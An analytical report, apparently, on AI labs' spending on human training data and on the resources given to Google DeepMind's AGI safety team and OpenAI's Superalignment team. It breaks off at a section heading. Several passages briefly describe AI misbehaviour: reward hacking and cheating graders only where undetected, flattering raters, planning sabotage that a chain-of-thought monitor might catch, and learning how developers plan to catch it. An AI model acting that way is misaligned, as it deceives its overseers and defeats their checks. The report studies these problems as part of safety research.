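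PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays a report, based on a different set of internal documents, that OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article presents the forecast as current and gives OpenAI's estimated revenue for 2025 as $4 billion.

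That estimate fits OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion but not its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. The forecast loss of $14 billion in 2026 also looks old, since OpenAI's operating loss was already $20.92 billion in 2025. The documents were therefore probably written in 2024, and the $500 million was probably for that year.

| If the $500 million was for | Research and development spending | Data as a share |
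|---|---|---|
| 2024 (more likely) | $7.81 billion | 6.4% |
| 2025 | $19.18 billion | 2.6% |

"Training data" may include licences for news archives and other existing text, so the share for human data could be smaller. In either year, OpenAI planned to spend far more on other research costs, mostly processors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training models in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026.

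The date also matters because the forecast of falling costs conflicts with what vendors and analysts described later. A reader who took the forecast for a recent plan might conclude that OpenAI was about to stop paying for human expertise. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel believed that OpenAI was spending more on data than Anthropic and many other labs, and that these purchases were central to recent improvements in its models. Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told The Verge that if the labs were right about where AI was heading, they would need less human data as models improved, but they were buying more than ever.

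### From preferences to expert tasks

In the early projects, almost any careful reader could choose the better of two answers. Goldman (2024) found in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* that by August 2024, AI companies were paying doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data. Matt Shumer, who ran an AI assistant start-up, told her that data at the level of a middle school pupil had once been good enough, but developers now needed experts.

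Simple preferences had proved a crude signal for this kind of work. Models learned tricks raters liked, such as telling users they had made an excellent point, and even experts' ratings often produced answers that only sounded more expert. Labs turned to grading rubrics, lists of specific things a good answer should contain. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

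One rubric can take ten hours or more to write and refine. At $30 an hour, that comes to $300, a few hundred times the price of a quick comparison. Lawyers and doctors cost much more per hour. People in the industry told The Verge that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. At $300 each, 100,000 rubrics would cost $30 million.

Labs next moved from judging models' answers to judging their actions in RL environments, which are simulated tasks or workplaces with automatic scoring. One example is a copy of a travel website where a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. The model tries many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. People still build the environment, write the tasks and decide what counts as success, but they don't have to judge each attempt.

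Barber and Denain asked 18 people at labs and environment companies about task prices for a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and very complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel say that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

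Here compute usually costs more than human work. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that labs use about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. At that rate, a $200 task would cost a twelfth as much as the compute used on it, and a $2,000 task about five-sixths as much. Mechanize has a commercial reason to stress the cost of compute, because a high cost strengthens the case for buying better tasks. Still, its estimate suggests the opposite of Zhu and Kang's.

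Anthropic has the largest reported budget. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. It would equal only about 8% of what Anthropic would spend in a year on compute for training, research and internal use at its rate in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may not have spent that much on RL environments, and its prospectus does not confirm the amount.

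Vendors have shifted toward selling what labs are paying for. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel, formerly a software seller, grew its annualized revenue from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year after it began selling finished datasets and environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment company in which Mercor's chief executive had invested.

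Labs still buy preference comparisons. Surge's Chen told The Verge that orders for the older kinds of data were still growing, and that the new kinds complemented them. But methods such as Constitutional AI showed that a model could make some of the simpler judgements, which gave labs more reason to pay people for the ones that models still made badly.

### Is any of it a safety budget?

Most of this money paid for capability work. Vendors say demand is highest in fields that combine economic value with answers that are easy to check, with software engineering first, followed by finance and consulting. Kourabi and Patel attribute OpenAI's high spending to the projects it had to supply, including ChatGPT Agent, a model that won a gold medal in a mathematics olympiad, and the consumer chatbot, but they do not mention a safety project.

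Some purchases serve safety directly. Sama's labels helped block abusive text, and Meta used some of its comparisons to train Llama 2 to avoid harmful answers. A rubric that rewards correct emergency advice makes medical answers safer and more useful. These purchases serve product safety, which addresses harms that a user or journalist would soon notice.

Environments also overlap with alignment research, though less obviously. Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that an environment's most important quality was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might search for the published solution or look at later versions of the same software. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues started from the same problem.

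Labs now pay vendors to prevent models from cheating in training, because a model that cheats wastes expensive compute and does poor work for customers. This commercial demand probably brings more money to the problem than alignment researchers could have raised alone. But vendors can fix only the tricks they find. A model that learns to cheat only where the grader cannot detect it would pass their checks, and its customers might be satisfied for a long time. Expert rubrics have a similar limit, since they help only with work that specialists can judge.

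Spending on human data was part of a safety budget only if a safety team could redirect it. An alignment team has a budget if it can take $5 million meant for coding tasks and spend it on testing whether experts notice a model's subtle mistakes, but not if it has to ask a product team for spare raters. Kourabi and Patel found that researchers on different teams at Google DeepMind bought environments for themselves, mainly for coding and computer use, so a safety researcher there might at least be able to place an order. At OpenAI, researchers send their requests to the central Human Data team.

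The InstructGPT researchers directed their own contractors. By 2025, spending on human data had grown from thousands of dollars to billions, and no public evidence shows that safety teams controlled a growing share of it. Judged by compute and money, this looks more like absorption than influence, although the evidence covers the industry's purchases, not any safety team's accounts. Those accounts may become even harder to reconstruct because OpenAI is building up its own data staff to avoid paying vendors' margins, so less of its spending will appear in vendors' revenue.

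## Google DeepMind's separate alignment and Gemini safety teams

DeepMind had a preference-trained chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Google built Gemini, its family of commercial language models, it set up other teams to make the product safe instead of staffing that work with DeepMind's alignment researchers. By 2026, the alignment group's leaders thought that keeping its own agenda had made them late to some useful work on current models.

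### Sparrow and the people who built it

DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked human raters to choose the best of several replies and, in a separate task, to try to make the model break one of 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice. They trained one kind of reward model to predict which replies people preferred and another to detect broken rules. After training with both, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations designed to provoke it. It could also search Google and show raters its evidence, so they did not have to judge factual claims from memory.

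The paper has 34 authors. Amelia (Mia) Glaese and Nat McAleese were the technical leads, and McAleese supervised the project with Geoffrey Irving and Lisa Anne Hendricks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu advised them. The researchers hoped that dialogue would eventually help people supervise stronger systems, for example by having a model argue for and against its own answers. They wrote that their rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use, and DeepMind never made Sparrow a public product.

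At least two of the project's leaders left after ChatGPT appeared. Glaese went to OpenAI, where she became a senior research leader. Irving joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, which announced his move in February 2024 (UKTN, 2024). The institute doesn't sell chatbots, so commercial competition for people who could train them explains at most part of these losses.

### The merger and the new safety organisation

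Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and also ran a second large AI research group, Google Brain. In April 2023 it merged the two under Hassabis as Google DeepMind, and that December it announced the first Gemini models. A lab known mainly for research now had to supply models for Google's products, and post-training became a permanent part of its work.

In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced an AI Safety and Alignment organisation led by Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at UC Berkeley who had worked at Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company. It would include a new team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, and would also build safeguards into Gemini. Innovation Village listed misleading medical advice, child safety and bias among the organisation's near-term concerns, and noted that Google would not say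 how many people it was hiring. In an email to TechCrunch, quoted on cur.at, Dragan said she wanted models to understand human preferences better and "to elicit informed oversight". Understanding preferences would help a product immediately, while informed oversight is closer to the long-term problem that Sparrow's researchers had in mind.

Two months later Google moved its responsible AI teams into DeepMind too. UKTN said the aim was a more unified department that could build safety research into development. DeepMind was a research lab, unlike the product group that had taken most of Meta's Responsible AI staff, but it now made Google's main AI product.

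By August 2024, Dragan's organisation had four main parts. The first two in the table formed the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which concentrates on risks to humanity's survival.

| Group | Main work |
|---|---|
| AGI Alignment | Interpretability, scalable oversight and other alignment research |
| Frontier Safety | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and the policy for responding to them |
| Gemini Safety | Safety training for current Gemini models |
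| Voices of All in Alignment | Alignment methods that allow for different values and viewpoints |

The AGI team said that month that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together these rates mean that it had nearly doubled:

$$1.39\times1.37\approx1.90$$

One member of the alignment team estimated its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, which implies that it had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. The estimate excluded people working on present-day safety. Google has not published figures that would show whether the team grew as fast as the rest of the lab, which expanded suddenly when it absorbed Google Brain. Still, the team's growth shows that Google kept investing in long-term safety.

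### Freedom to choose long-term problems

The team's clearest advantage was its freedom to choose research questions. In 2022, members of DeepMind's Alignment team could start a project if they persuaded their manager that it would reduce existential risk and found enough colleagues to work on it. The rule was much the same in 2025. Rohin Shah, one of the AGI team's leaders, estimated that his views determined about half of its priorities, through a mixture of authority, persuasion and deference. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks more often.

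This freedom allowed the team to work on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. By August 2024 the team's experiments had gone badly. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate worked much worse than giving the judge that information. When everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team thought the arguments were good and the judges poor, so it began training better judges.

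Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the scalable oversight group still spends most of its effort on experiments with debate, a project that a product manager would probably have cancelled. The team has dropped other research when it seemed unpromising, including attempts to explain why neural networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data. In each case, the stated reason was the research's value for safety, not Gemini's schedule.

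### What protected the team

Google's advertising business could pay for alignment research whether or not it improved a chatbot, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep persuading investors. Shah wrote in February 2025 that he was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on his team. He also said that a shortage of computing power was not holding back any current project. He estimated that 10% more people would help about ten times as much as 10% more compute.

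These statements come from a recruitment post, and a manager trying to attract applicants has good reason to describe his resources generously. The claim about compute is also easier to satisfy for a team of a few dozen people than for one that wants to train its own large models. Still, Shah was describing current projects to people who might soon work on them and would have noticed if he was badly wrong.

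The team also had protection from DeepMind's founders. Shane Legg, a co-founder who co-wrote the 2017 preference-training paper, was its executive sponsor, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that he led the lab's AGI Safety Council. Shah argues that the founders' concern was sincere because they were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when that interest could only harm their reputations. The lab has had an AGI safety team since 2016. This history is good evidence against the charge that DeepMind invented its safety research for publicity, but it is less useful for predicting what Google will do, because the founders no longer make all the decisions. Shah acknowledged that some people with influence at the company did not take AGI safety seriously, and that more immediate problems constantly competed for attention.

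The division of labour gave the AGI team a third form of protection. Gemini Safety handled most of the work that each release required, so launch dates did not set the AGI team's timetable. When a reader asked in 2024 why the team did not concentrate on attacks against current models, a member replied that most practical safety work had little to do with the problems AGI safety researchers study, especially misaligned goals. The member guessed that doing only practical work would slow their research by roughly a factor of ten. The team still did some of it, partly because researchers find problems in real products that they would not have thought of.

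The two teams were never completely separate. The AGI team tested Gemini models for dangerous capabilities, and its members said there was no sharp boundary between their work and Gemini Safety's. Google sometimes recruited for both teams at once, as in the Built In listing *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*. Under Google DeepMind's listing *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety*, one manager in a post-training programme office coordinates both Gemini's safety work and the AGI research portfolio.

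### What the distance cost

The team could not get every good safety idea into Gemini. Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that Google has to produce one set of model weights that meets perhaps 100 requirements, including following instructions, running quickly, working in many languages and behaving safely. He said a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, even when researchers have many more to propose.

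Shah advises outside researchers to treat AI companies as apathetic, although he thinks they do care. He says a proposal has a better chance if it spells out exactly what the company should do and shows that it won't compromise any other requirement. He said his own team had plenty of ideas and increasingly needed software engineers who would "do the obvious thing and land it", more than people who wanted to write a clever paper. He also said that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

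Farquhar and Shah (2026) described a drawback of the team's independence in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. They wrote that their focus on future systems had "likely led us to be late on impactful opportunities" with present ones. They still considered the focus a strength, since much of the work on current models might not apply to more dangerous ones, and they thought some of their research might not have happened without them.

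In 2024 the team's interpretability research concentrated on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can recognise. The team released a large free collection of them for outside researchers. Results on practical tasks were mostly negative, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Some members then worked on probes, small classifiers used to check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Google now uses these in Gemini. Adding them was a complex change that affected many parts of Google's systems, and Shah and Farquhar credit the company's safety policy with prompting staff to start early enough.

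### Tests, launches and the argument over commitments

That policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, is the team's most visible influence on the wider company. First published in 2024, it sets out levels of dangerous capability and the protections Google might need at each. The team led the work on a policy for all of Google, where many products use frontier models, and had to persuade people well outside the lab. It agreed with critics that the first version contained no commitments, but argued that the science was too young for them and that what mattered was whether Google did the work. The team tested Gemini 1.5 and thought the results ruled out extreme risk with high confidence.

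Shah still opposes firm promises. He told Wiblin that researchers once wanted to add more writing about alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Many now want to remove it, because a model might learn to imitate a malicious AI or find out how its developers plan to catch it. A company that had promised to add the data would have committed itself to a mistake.

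The example is a strong argument against promising particular techniques, but a weaker one against promising a result, such as not releasing a model whose dangers the company cannot control. Without such a promise, safety staff have to persuade managers each time, as Anthropic's staff now do.

According to Shah, the lab runs product safety tests before every release to see whether the model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and it will not launch if the results are bad enough. He thinks people put too much emphasis on testing for catastrophic capabilities before each release, because capabilities grow fairly smoothly and developers can predict them. The team responsible for long-term risk is therefore not asking for the veto over launches that outsiders might expect it to want. There is no public example of it stopping a Gemini release.

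### Moving closer to Gemini

The team used to avoid working on Gemini's current priorities because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now has a group called Deep Alignment, which looks for projects that should also work on later models and then helps the Gemini teams put them into production. Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change. Current models may resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them could carry over. Early decisions about training may also affect later models. And if AI advances very quickly, there may be no time to wait for a better system to study.

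Some of the team's newer work concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Many researchers distrusted this text because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The team argued that the mismatch mostly occurs on easy tasks, where the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. It also argued that on a hard task, such as planning undetected sabotage, the model has to write down at least some of its reasoning, and a monitor can read it. The team has worked with Google's security staff to add monitoring to AI agents that the company uses internally.

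Product-side recruitment has changed in the same direction. In June 2026, Google advertised a Gemini Safety job designing post-training methods and taking them "from research to production" (Google, 2026). The role includes working with the AGI team to apply its alignment research. This gives the AGI team a way to get its work into Gemini that it lacked when it kept away from Gemini's priorities.

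It could also be the beginning of the team's absorption. Farquhar and Shah expect a growing share of the team's effort to go into putting research into practice. They also plan to continue research on aligning very powerful systems and say they do not want to lose sight of it. The posts do not give the number of people on each kind of work, so outsiders cannot tell whether long-term research is shrinking or the team is adding engineers. Frontier Safety is just as hard to interpret. The AGI team did much of that work in 2024, but the work now involves many teams across Google. The AGI team's ideas now reach further, but its members presumably have less control over how those ideas are used.

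### New leadership in August 2026

Shah led the AGI team in July 2026. The leadership above the team changed the following month, when Hassabis stopped running the lab. He became the lab's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Bonk (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* that Kavukcuoglu, who had advised the Sparrow project with Hassabis, became a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu appears to have succeeded Hassabis as head of the lab.

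Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the restructuring to model delays and a series of prominent departures. A Gemini update planned for June had not appeared, and Google's shares fell 4% on the day of the announcement. A few weeks earlier, Farquhar and Shah had told applicants in their recruitment post that the team had "significant leadership support". Much of that support had come from founders who cared about AGI safety before they had a product to sell. The team now depends more on executives whose immediate problem is releasing the next Gemini model.

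## Superalignment and the promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, seven months after it launched ChatGPT. The team's job was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Google DeepMind's alignment group had grown gradually and without a public budget, but Superalignment started with a deadline and a promised share of OpenAI's processors. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company promised with what the team apparently got.

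### A problem that human feedback could not solve

OpenAI set out the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and thought such AI could arrive by the end of the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder and board member, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

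The team expected preference training to fail once models became more capable than their judges, because people judge difficult work poorly. People choosing between two programs of a million lines each, one with a well-hidden flaw, will probably pick the one that looks tidier. Training on such choices teaches the model to write tidy programs, whether or not they are safe. Leike knew the method's commercial strengths and its limits because he had co-led alignment work on GPT-4 a few months earlier.

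OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. To train this system, the team would have AI models help people judge other models' answers. It would also study how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Next, it would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. A small group would direct a great deal of computation, so a shortage of processors would hurt this team more than most.

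The plan separated long-term alignment from the preference training used in products. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), the old alignment team had worked on training models with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate answers, and training them to do alignment research. Superalignment concentrated on the last two. Leike said most of the old team had joined the new one. OpenAI said Superalignment's work would add to its efforts to make ChatGPT and other current models safe, which other teams would continue.

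The people who had made preference training work on a commercial model could now spend their time on a replacement for preference training, which no customer was asking for. The influence reading would predict this, but OpenAI's managers also had a practical reason to offer the compute, because rival labs wanted people with the skills of Leike's team. Leike told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated the company for *The New Yorker*, that the promised compute had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A promise can help a company keep staff as soon as the company makes it, even though the company doesn't have to pay for it until later.

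### How much compute OpenAI had promised

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment over four years. The words "to date" suggest that this meant a fifth of what OpenAI had already secured by then. Many people took it to mean a fifth of the company's total computing power, which would have been a much larger commitment.

Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then, that it used 100 units in the following year, and that its use doubled every year after that. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units, or five a year for four years. The team's share of the company's compute in year *n* would be

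$$\frac{0.2\times100/4}{100\times2^{\,n-1}}=\frac{5\%}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

The team's share starts at 5% and halves every year. On a more generous reading, the 100 units are the work that OpenAI's 2023 processors could do each year, and the team gets a fifth of those processors for the whole period. On an even more generous reading, the team gets a fifth of all the compute the company uses each year.

| Year | Company's compute | Fixed 20 units, spread evenly | A fifth of the 2023 processors every year | A fifth of each year's compute |
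|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Second | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Third | 400 | 5 (1.3%) | 20 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
| Fourth | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.5%) | 160 (20%) |
| All four | 1,500 | 20 (1.3%) | 80 (5.3%) | 300 (20%) |

The team would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous. The numbers are invented, but doubling is a reasonable assumption because OpenAI's research and development spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

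The team had the same trouble interpreting the promise. One person familiar with its work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. In the example above, OpenAI could technically keep its promise of 20 units by providing two in each of the first three years and 14 in the last. But a team with four years to solve a problem needs to run most of its experiments before the final year.

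Even the narrowest version of the promise was large for a small research group. *The New Yorker* estimated that the compute could be worth more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, that is $250 million a year, or $10 million a year for each of the roughly 25 people on the team when it closed. The commitment was more modest for the company, since $250 million is about 3% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. Leike publicly welcomed the promise at the time and said that 20% was not a small amount.

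### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team never received a special allocation to meet the 20% promise. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly compute budget. Researchers could ask for extra processors between budgets, known internally as "flex" compute, if a new project needed them, but managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

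In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute rather than the promised 20%, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*, and Fortune (2026) describes the article as the result of a year and a half of investigation. A researcher on the team said most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Team members thought the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its published denial does not give another figure for the team's share.

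The percentages alone do not prove that OpenAI broke the narrowest version of its promise. An even division of the 20 units over four years would have given the team five units a year, or about four in the roughly ten months it lasted. Its share of the company's compute would then depend on how fast the company was growing. If OpenAI used 250 units in that first year instead of 100, five units would be only 2% of the total. The 1% to 2% figure probably also counts the processors that served ChatGPT's users, so the team's share of research compute may have been higher.

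The refused requests are stronger evidence. If OpenAI had been delivering a fixed amount of compute on a schedule, managers could have told the team how much remained and when it would arrive. Instead they kept refusing the team's requests, even though its total use was far below 20% on any interpretation of the promise. According to Farrow and Marantz, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. That remark is hard to reconcile with a plan to deliver most of the compute later.

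The team still published research, including its best-known paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, in December 2023. The paper used small models in place of human supervisors and large models in place of superhuman AI. When the researchers trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 usually did better than the weaker model, but not as well as it could have with correct answers. The method worked worse for training reward models, which supported the team's view that ordinary preference training might scale badly. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

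### OpenAI's later interpretation

In July 2024, after the team had closed, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. According to Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking or, if it no longer planned to dedicate 20%, what share safety research was getting. In a letter reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years. Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". Neither gave a figure for the compute OpenAI had provided so far.

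The original announcement partly supports this interpretation. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, the compute was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI had distinguished from the safety of ChatGPT. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include testing a new voice feature or training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

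Preference training makes a model both safer and more useful, so OpenAI could count much of its post-training compute towards the promised 20% without giving alignment researchers any more processors. That makes the promise much easier to keep and almost impossible to check. A company-wide quota would measure safety teams' influence only if OpenAI said which work counted and who chose that work.

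### The resignations of Sutskever and Leike

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike immediately followed with a post that read "I resigned" (Fortune (2024)). Three days later, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point", according to a second Fortune report (2024). He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes struggled to get compute.

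Sutskever's farewell was much warmer, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Such statements are hard to interpret because departing staff could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity for similar reasons. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the company would change the agreements. Leike's public criticism is more persuasive because it could have cost him money, though he soon joined a competitor, Anthropic.

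OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. The team had more than three of its four years left. Schulman, who already led post-training, took over responsibility for alignment research. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, so a team of 25 was at most about 3% of the staff.

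### Half of the long-term safety staff

The departures continued through the summer. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated walkout.

Among those who left, Jeffrey Wu had been on the Reflection team and was one of InstructGPT's primary authors, and Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Between May and August, Fortune named 13 people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and Kokotajlo. This is close to the 14 departures that Kokotajlo's estimate implies, though he may not have been counting exactly the same people.

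OpenAI was growing rapidly at the same time. According to Obsolete, the company had 1,700 employees by October 2024, more than twice as many as a year earlier. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, AGI safety researchers fell from about 4% of its staff to about 1%. The share fell partly because OpenAI hired more sales and product staff, but the number of safety researchers also fell. Measured by headcount, this is the clearest loss in any of the cases.

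Kokotajlo's count covers only people concerned with future, more powerful systems. Goldman noted in an earlier article, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024), that many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety in a wider sense. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar research. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

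### The board crisis and other causes

The team's loss of compute coincided with a struggle for control of OpenAI. In November 2023 the board, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never went back to work. According to Kahn's sources, he had no access to the team's research after Thanksgiving and did not direct it, so Leike led the team alone for about six of its ten months.

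Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems worsened after the crisis, and another said they had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be right, and Murati's reported view that the promise was never realistic is consistent with an early shortage. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for processors.

This doesn't fit well with the view that commercial demand for preference training gave safety researchers influence. Leike had helped create a technique on which OpenAI's main product depended, but his expertise did not get his team the compute it wanted. Sutskever's standing probably came mostly from being a co-founder, chief scientist and board member. OpenAI valued Leike enough to make him a generous offer in 2023. By 2024, other people in the company could do preference training, and the threat of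 losing him apparently did not make managers keep to that offer.

Commercial demand is a plausible reason for the shortage, since serving ChatGPT's users and training its next versions both required processors. Executives may also have distrusted a team whose leader had tried to remove their boss, or thought other research was more promising. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of compute by project, so outsiders cannot tell who got the processors that Superalignment was refused.

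Sutskever's public testimony suggests that his own reasons for leaving OpenAI had little to do with compute. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had compiled a 52-page document about Altman's alleged dishonesty. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. In an earlier deposition, quoted by CTech, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He founded Safe Superintelligence soon after leaving.

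Others had different complaints. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. He was already considering leaving before the board crisis, but the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". Policy researcher Gretchen Krueger suggested in her farewell note that technology companies can weaken critics by dividing them. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the Superalignment announcement, for leaking information, so he did not resign over research budgets.

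Some of these disputes still had a commercial background. Hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since ChatGPT's launch, often from product, sales and marketing jobs, and their priorities differed from those of the early researchers. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Murati frequently had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Its sources said staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May. Superalignment was not responsible for testing that model, but Leike's complaint about shiny products came a few days after its release.

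### Whether the team should have been separate

OpenAI said it was folding the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information that the change might be sensible, because keeping the team separate could create an "us-versus-them" relationship with the researchers building new models. Safety methods have an effect only if they are used in a model, and researchers can prevent problems earlier if they work beside the people training it. The Model Behavior team's later move into post-training offered the same advantage. Google DeepMind's alignment group later acknowledged that it had probably been late to some useful work because it was distant from current models.

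Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took a similar position in their reply to Leike. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and harmony between safety and capabilities. They thought experience with each new model would help make the next one safe. If advanced models turn out to resemble current ones, this approach could do more good than a small team working on theoretical dangers. It might also solve the compute problem, since an experiment within a major training project doesn't need its own budget.

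The argument for a separate team is that advanced models may fail in ways that current ones do not. Superalignment existed because people may eventually be unable to tell whether a model's work is good. Customers and product testers are unlikely to notice this problem first, so relying closely on their feedback could reward a model that fools everyone involved. Researchers have to study the problem before it affects sales, but they will find it hard to compete with projects due next month for processors.

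Dissolving the team also removed the people best placed to insist on the promised compute. A researcher in a general research group can still ask a manager for more processors, but has no public team budget to show that the company has fallen short. The Information noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI later closed other teams concerned with AGI's effects, including AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and moved their members elsewhere.

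Some critics of Superalignment's agenda would not see any of this as a loss. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent researchers who thought in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were overblown. On that view, OpenAI was right to favour work on current models. According to Tech Brew, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that his "vibes" did not match much traditional AI safety work, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

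Superalignment is weak evidence that separating a safety team from other research fails. Google DeepMind's team was also separate for years but kept growing, with support from the lab's founders and no reported shortage of compute. Superalignment had its own agenda but had to ask the executives responsible for the rest of OpenAI's research for any compute beyond its quarterly budget. Its move into the wider research group was not a fair test of integration either, because the team had just lost both its leaders and more members left within months.

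## OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams

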